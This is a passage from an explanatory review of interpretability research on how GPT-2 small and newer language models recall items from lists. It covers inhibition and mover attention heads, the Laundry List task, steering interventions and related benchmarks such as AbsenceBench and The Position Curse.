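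The substitute for the softmax weights included components that had no real role. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) used the actual softmax weights instead and removed signals one at a time until the head's attention fell below a threshold. The average IOI circuit in GPT-2 small shrank from 639 connections to 154, and most of the remaining signals used a single QK direction.

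The new traces also support the steering result. When Franco and colleagues grouped GPT-2 small's circuits by similarity, the circuits split cleanly by which name came first, and the signals reaching head 9.9 in the two groups pointed in roughly opposite directions. When the correct name comes second, four heads mark it with a feature automatically described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 writes the same feature at the final word, and head 9.9 attends to the position where the features match. When the correct name comes first, the model instead relies on vaguer cues about sentence structure. A language model wrote these descriptions, and the researchers treat them as suggestive. In Pythia-160m, the circuits grouped by the wording of the prompt instead, so the role of name order may be particular to GPT-2 small.

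### Several functions within one head

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) studied whether a single head does several jobs at once. They split every attention head and MLP of GPT-2 small into singular directions, and trained a mask to keep as few directions as possible while preserving the model's predictions. With about 9% of the directions, the model was 70% accurate on IOI, compared with 79% for the full model.

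In mover head 9.6, one of the retained directions separated names from action words such as "went" and "gave". Another responded strongly to names, often more at their first mention, and a third responded almost only to the first token of the text. A label such as "mover head" therefore describes only part of what the head computes. Ahmad and colleagues caution that their masks don't establish the causal role of each direction. They also acknowledge that they assumed, without proof, that singular directions correspond to separate functions.

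Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, avoided that assumption by learning the components from the model's activations. These components need not be at right angles, and there can be many more of them than the SVD allows. In GPT-2 small, they again found connections from duplicate token head 3.0 and induction head 5.5 to inhibition head 8.6, and from 8.6 to the mover heads. Deleting one pair of query and key components from 8.6 greatly reduced its attention to the repeated name. The route through the inhibition heads therefore also appears when the weights are divided in a quite different way. However, the deletion tested what makes head 8.6 attend to the name, not the signal it sends to the mover heads.

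## Why list recall fails, and what the intervention improves

The IOI task has only two candidate names, so it can't show how many items the inhibition channel can tell apart. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick therefore designed the Laundry List task, in which the number of candidates can grow. The first sentence of each prompt lists N objects to buy. The second repeats them in a different order but stops before the last one, which the model must name. A prompt with three objects might read "Today, I need to buy a pencil, a cup and an apple. First, I will buy the apple, then the pencil, and then the", and the right answer would be "cup".

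"Talking Heads" draws the objects from a pool of 22 nouns, such as "notebook", "leash" and "steak", and uses 250 prompts for each N from 3 to 20. The second list is shuffled and worded differently from the first, so an induction head can't find the answer just by continuing a repeated pattern. The model has to recognize which object is missing and retrieve it from the first list.

GPT-2 small was right on 64% of the three-object prompts and about half of the four-object prompts, where guessing among the listed objects would give 33% and 25%. Its accuracy kept falling as the lists grew. The model is also strongly biased towards the last object in the list, whether or not it is the missing one, so reordering the objects can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

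"Talking Heads" also tested larger models from the Pythia family and from OPT, a family that Meta released in 2022. Models of up to 6.9 billion parameters got worse with longer lists too, but more slowly. The largest Pythia model tested still did well with about 10 objects. The paper does not claim that scaling can't solve the problem. It says bigger models should have more capacity, and leaves open whether they solve the task in a different way.

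In GPT-2 small, the inhibition heads are highly active just before the last object. They attend to all the repeated objects, and mover head 9.9 then attends less to them. This is the IOI mechanism with more items to exclude, so "Talking Heads" uses the same components to study how the model selects an item from a list.

### A map of list positions

On IOI prompts, scaling a single inhibition component was enough to move head 9.9's attention from one name to the other. On longer lists, scaling it moved the attention only to the first or last object and did not distinguish among the objects in between.

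A simplified calculation suggests why. If everything else in the model stays fixed, setting a component to strength α changes head 9.9's attention score for object j roughly along a straight line:

scoreⱼ = aⱼ + α · bⱼ

Here aⱼ is the object's score without the component, and bⱼ is how strongly the component affects that object. At a large positive α, the object with the largest b scores highest, and at a large negative α, the one with the smallest b does. An object in the middle can score highest only in a limited range of α, if at all. With three components, each object has three such numbers, which define a point in space. An object can score highest at large settings if its point is a corner of the shape that encloses all the points. A three-dimensional shape can have any number of corners, while a line segment has only two. But as the number of corners grows, neighbouring ones must sit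 closer together or differ less sharply, so the signal must be more precise to select the right one.

"Talking Heads" varied three components together, one each from heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. It left out head 7.3 because removing that head's component had the least effect on IOI. The paper names the three components as 7.9.6, 8.6.2 and 8.6.10, but the last is probably a slip for 8.10.1, the component of head 8.10 used in the steering test. Each component took values from −100 to 100 in steps of 10, giving 21³ = 9,261 combinations. For each combination, the study ran all 250 prompts of a given length and recorded which list position head 9.9 attended to most on average. Each list length took about 12 hours on one graphics card.

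The resulting map has a separate region for each position in the list, and each added object takes up a wedge between the regions for the first and last objects. The regions depend on position, not on the particular objects, because every setting was averaged over prompts with different objects. At around 9 or 10 objects, the wedges become small and start to break up, though there is no sharp threshold. Additional maps show irregularities at 8 and 10 objects, but "Talking Heads" describes the space as otherwise very well structured. It also notes that its range of settings may not be the best one.

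### Pointing the mover head at the right object

"Talking Heads" then used the map to improve the model's answers. For each prompt, the intervention set the three components to values from the region for the missing object's position. Accuracy rose from 64% to 86% with three objects, and to about 51% with eight. The modified model did about as well on a given number of objects as the unmodified model did on half as many.

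The correct setting for the inhibition channel depends on the position of the answer, so whoever applies it must already know which object is missing. The intervention therefore can't improve the model's answers in ordinary use. It shows that the inhibition channel can direct the mover head to a chosen object, which the model then often names. Because the intervention replaces the step in which the model compares the two lists, it doesn't show that GPT-2 small can work out which object to choose.

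The size of the gain is also somewhat uncertain. The paper describes one set of 250 prompts for each list length and does not mention separate prompts for choosing the settings. If the settings were chosen and scored on the same prompts, the results may be too favourable, especially for long lists, because with eight objects only about 31 prompts would have the answer in any given position. Neighbouring settings tend to have similar effects, which reduces the risk of choosing one that did well by chance. Chance variation alone is unlikely to explain the gain at three objects, since the standard error of an accuracy near 64% on 250 prompts is about 3 percentage points.

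In the list experiments that *Talking Heads* reports, the gain came from setting activations while the model ran. The weight edits it describes tested the inhibition signal on IOI. The abstract, however, says that both manipulating the model's internal representations and editing its weights improved performance on the list task.

### Does crowding explain the errors?

"Talking Heads" proposes two explanations for GPT-2 small's failures. The first is that the model learned to represent list positions in a three-dimensional space but can't move through it well enough on its own. The second is that longer lists divide the space into ever smaller regions, which makes the right one harder to hit.

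Crowding cannot be the whole explanation, because the model gets 36% of the three-object prompts wrong even though the regions are still large. More than half of those errors disappear when the intervention points the model to the right region. In those cases the mover head could still retrieve the object, so the problem was selecting it. With eight objects, almost half of the answers remain wrong even when the intervention points to the correct position. The channel may be running out of room, but there could be other causes. For example, heads other than 9.9 also copy words, and the intervention may not redirect them equally well.

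Dilution is another possible cause. A head's attention weights add up to one, so an inhibition head that attends to every repeated object gives each one less attention as the list grows. The signal against each object could therefore weaken even if the space had plenty of room. Measuring where the signal falls on the map when the unmodified model makes a mistake could separate these explanations, but the paper does not report this measurement.

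Later research supports part of the crowding explanation. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) examines how language models recall which items a text has paired, using prompts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" It tests whether models find the answer by its position or in some other way. The study covers nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

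To find out, they patched the residual-stream vector at the last token of one prompt into a run on another. In the prompt that received the vector, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Tim. In the prompt that supplied it, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. The model's answer then indicates what information the vector carried:

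- "Jam" means that it carried a position, because Ann is in the second pair of the supplying prompt and jam is in the second pair of the receiving one.
- "Ale" means that it carried the name Ann, which the model used to look up Ann's drink. The researchers call this the lexical mechanism.
- "Pie" means that it carried a direct pointer to the answer itself, which they call the reflexive mechanism.

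In lists of 20 groups, each linking three items instead of two, position almost entirely determined the answer near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the answers. Many of the other answers were items close to the indicated position, so the position signal was imprecise rather than absent. The other two mechanisms compensated for this. A formula combining all three had 95% agreement with the models' next-word probabilities.

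The blurred middle resembles the narrow wedges in GPT-2 small. The result also suggests why the Laundry List task is hard. Its prompts don't include a paired word for looking up the missing object, so the lexical mechanism can't help. But Gur-Arieh and colleagues replaced the entire residual-stream vector, so their experiment does not show how many directions carry the position signal, or whether a lack of room in those directions causes the blurring.

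Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, tested a different kind of crowding, in which a model might confuse two entities because it represents them with similar vectors. In each prompt, they assigned a task to each of several entities and later asked for the task of one of them. They used that entity's position in the list and the overlap between the entity vectors to try to predict which trials a model would get wrong.

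AUROC measures the quality of the predictions. It is the probability that a randomly chosen error receives a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Predictions from position alone scored between 0.593 and 0.843 across seven models. Adding overlap barely changed these scores, by between −0.0005 and +0.0048. When a model gave a wrong answer, it named the task of the most similar entity in only 12 to 19% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance.

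This counts against confusion between similar items as the main cause of errors, but it doesn't directly test the inhibition channel. The study measured overlap where the prompt introduces each entity, whereas the inhibition heads write their signal at the end of the prompt. The crowding in *Talking Heads* is also between positions, whatever objects occupy them, so errors that depend on position are consistent with it. Ravulapalli and Chadha also placed 256 tokens of unrelated text between the list and the question. Their models did best on early items, while GPT-2 small favours the last object on the Laundry List task.

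They also point out that accuracy alone can't reveal where recall fails. Suppose that a model retains an item with probability s, finds a retained item with probability a, and otherwise guesses with a chance b of being right. Its accuracy is then

p = b + (1 − b) · s · a

Accuracy depends only on the product of s and a, so poor storage and poor access can produce identical results. An intervention can sometimes distinguish them. If pointing GPT-2 small at the right position corrects its answer, the object must still have been available, so the model originally failed to access it.

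### Related tasks in newer models

The limits also depend on the task. Ravulapalli and Chadha measured a model's limit as the number of pairs at which its recall fell more than halfway from its single-pair level to chance. For Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, this limit stayed between 3 and 6, and it was 4 for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. On the Laundry List task, a Pythia model of that same size did well with about 10 objects. The median limit in pairs was 3 for models with training methods from before 2023 and 16 for models with newer methods, although the two groups overlapped.

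For larger models, the closest benchmark to the Laundry List task is *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025). The model is given a document and a copy with about 10% of its lines or numbers removed, and must list what was removed. The documents are poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code. The score, F1, is lower when the model overlooks a missing item or lists one that is not missing.

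Of the 14 models tested in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning did best, averaging 71.2%. It scored 95.4% on number sequences but only 30.9% on code changes, where no model scored above 40%. All these models are now several generations old. Three of them did far better when asked to find inserted lines instead of missing ones, with an average difference of 56.9%. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average. Fu and colleagues suggest that attention has trouble with omissions because a gap contains no token to attend to.

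The inhibition heads in GPT-2 small can get around this problem by suppressing the repeated objects so that the model copies the remaining one. But the Laundry List task has only one missing object, and the model always has to output it at the end of the second list. A poem in AbsenceBench has at least 100 lines, with several missing from unknown places. Suppressing every repeated line would be much harder, and the model would also have to detect when it had listed all the missing lines.

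Newer models have also had trouble with much shorter lists when the question asks for an item by its position. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *The Position Curse*, asked models for items such as the third from the start or the second from the end. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to name the second-to-last letter of a four-letter list without intermediate reasoning, and it was wrong 27% of the time.

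Counting backwards was usually harder than counting forwards. In lists of 20 letters, the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 found the right item 83.9% of the time when counting from the start and 16.1% when counting from the end. The model counted the items in a list perfectly, so losing track of the list's length didn't cause these errors. Zhang and colleagues speculate that models label each item with its forward position as they read. Finding an item from the end would then require a subtraction, which may be hard to do in a single step.

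Reasoning helped some of the larger models but made little difference to the two smallest. When Qwen3.6-35B-A3B could write up to 256 tokens before answering, its average accuracy rose from 63% to 94%, with most of the gain on backward questions. Fine-tuning on position questions also helped, including on a separate test of Python list expressions, where one 4-billion-parameter model improved from 32.2% to 70.8%.

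These questions state the position and ask for the item. The Laundry List prompt mentions no position, so the model has to compare two lists to work out which item to retrieve. A model could therefore have a usable internal signal for list positions but fail to connect it to a phrase such as "second from the end". Another model might handle such phrases well but fail to notice a missing item.

Larger models may also select list items in other ways. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* describes attention heads that pick out items matching a criterion, such as "find the fruit". These heads encode the criterion in their queries. When researchers transferred the encoded criterion to a prompt with a different list, it selected the matching items there. "Missing from the second list" is a harder criterion than "fruit" because it depends on the contents of another list, not just on the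 object. These heads could apply it only after other parts of the model had compared the two lists.
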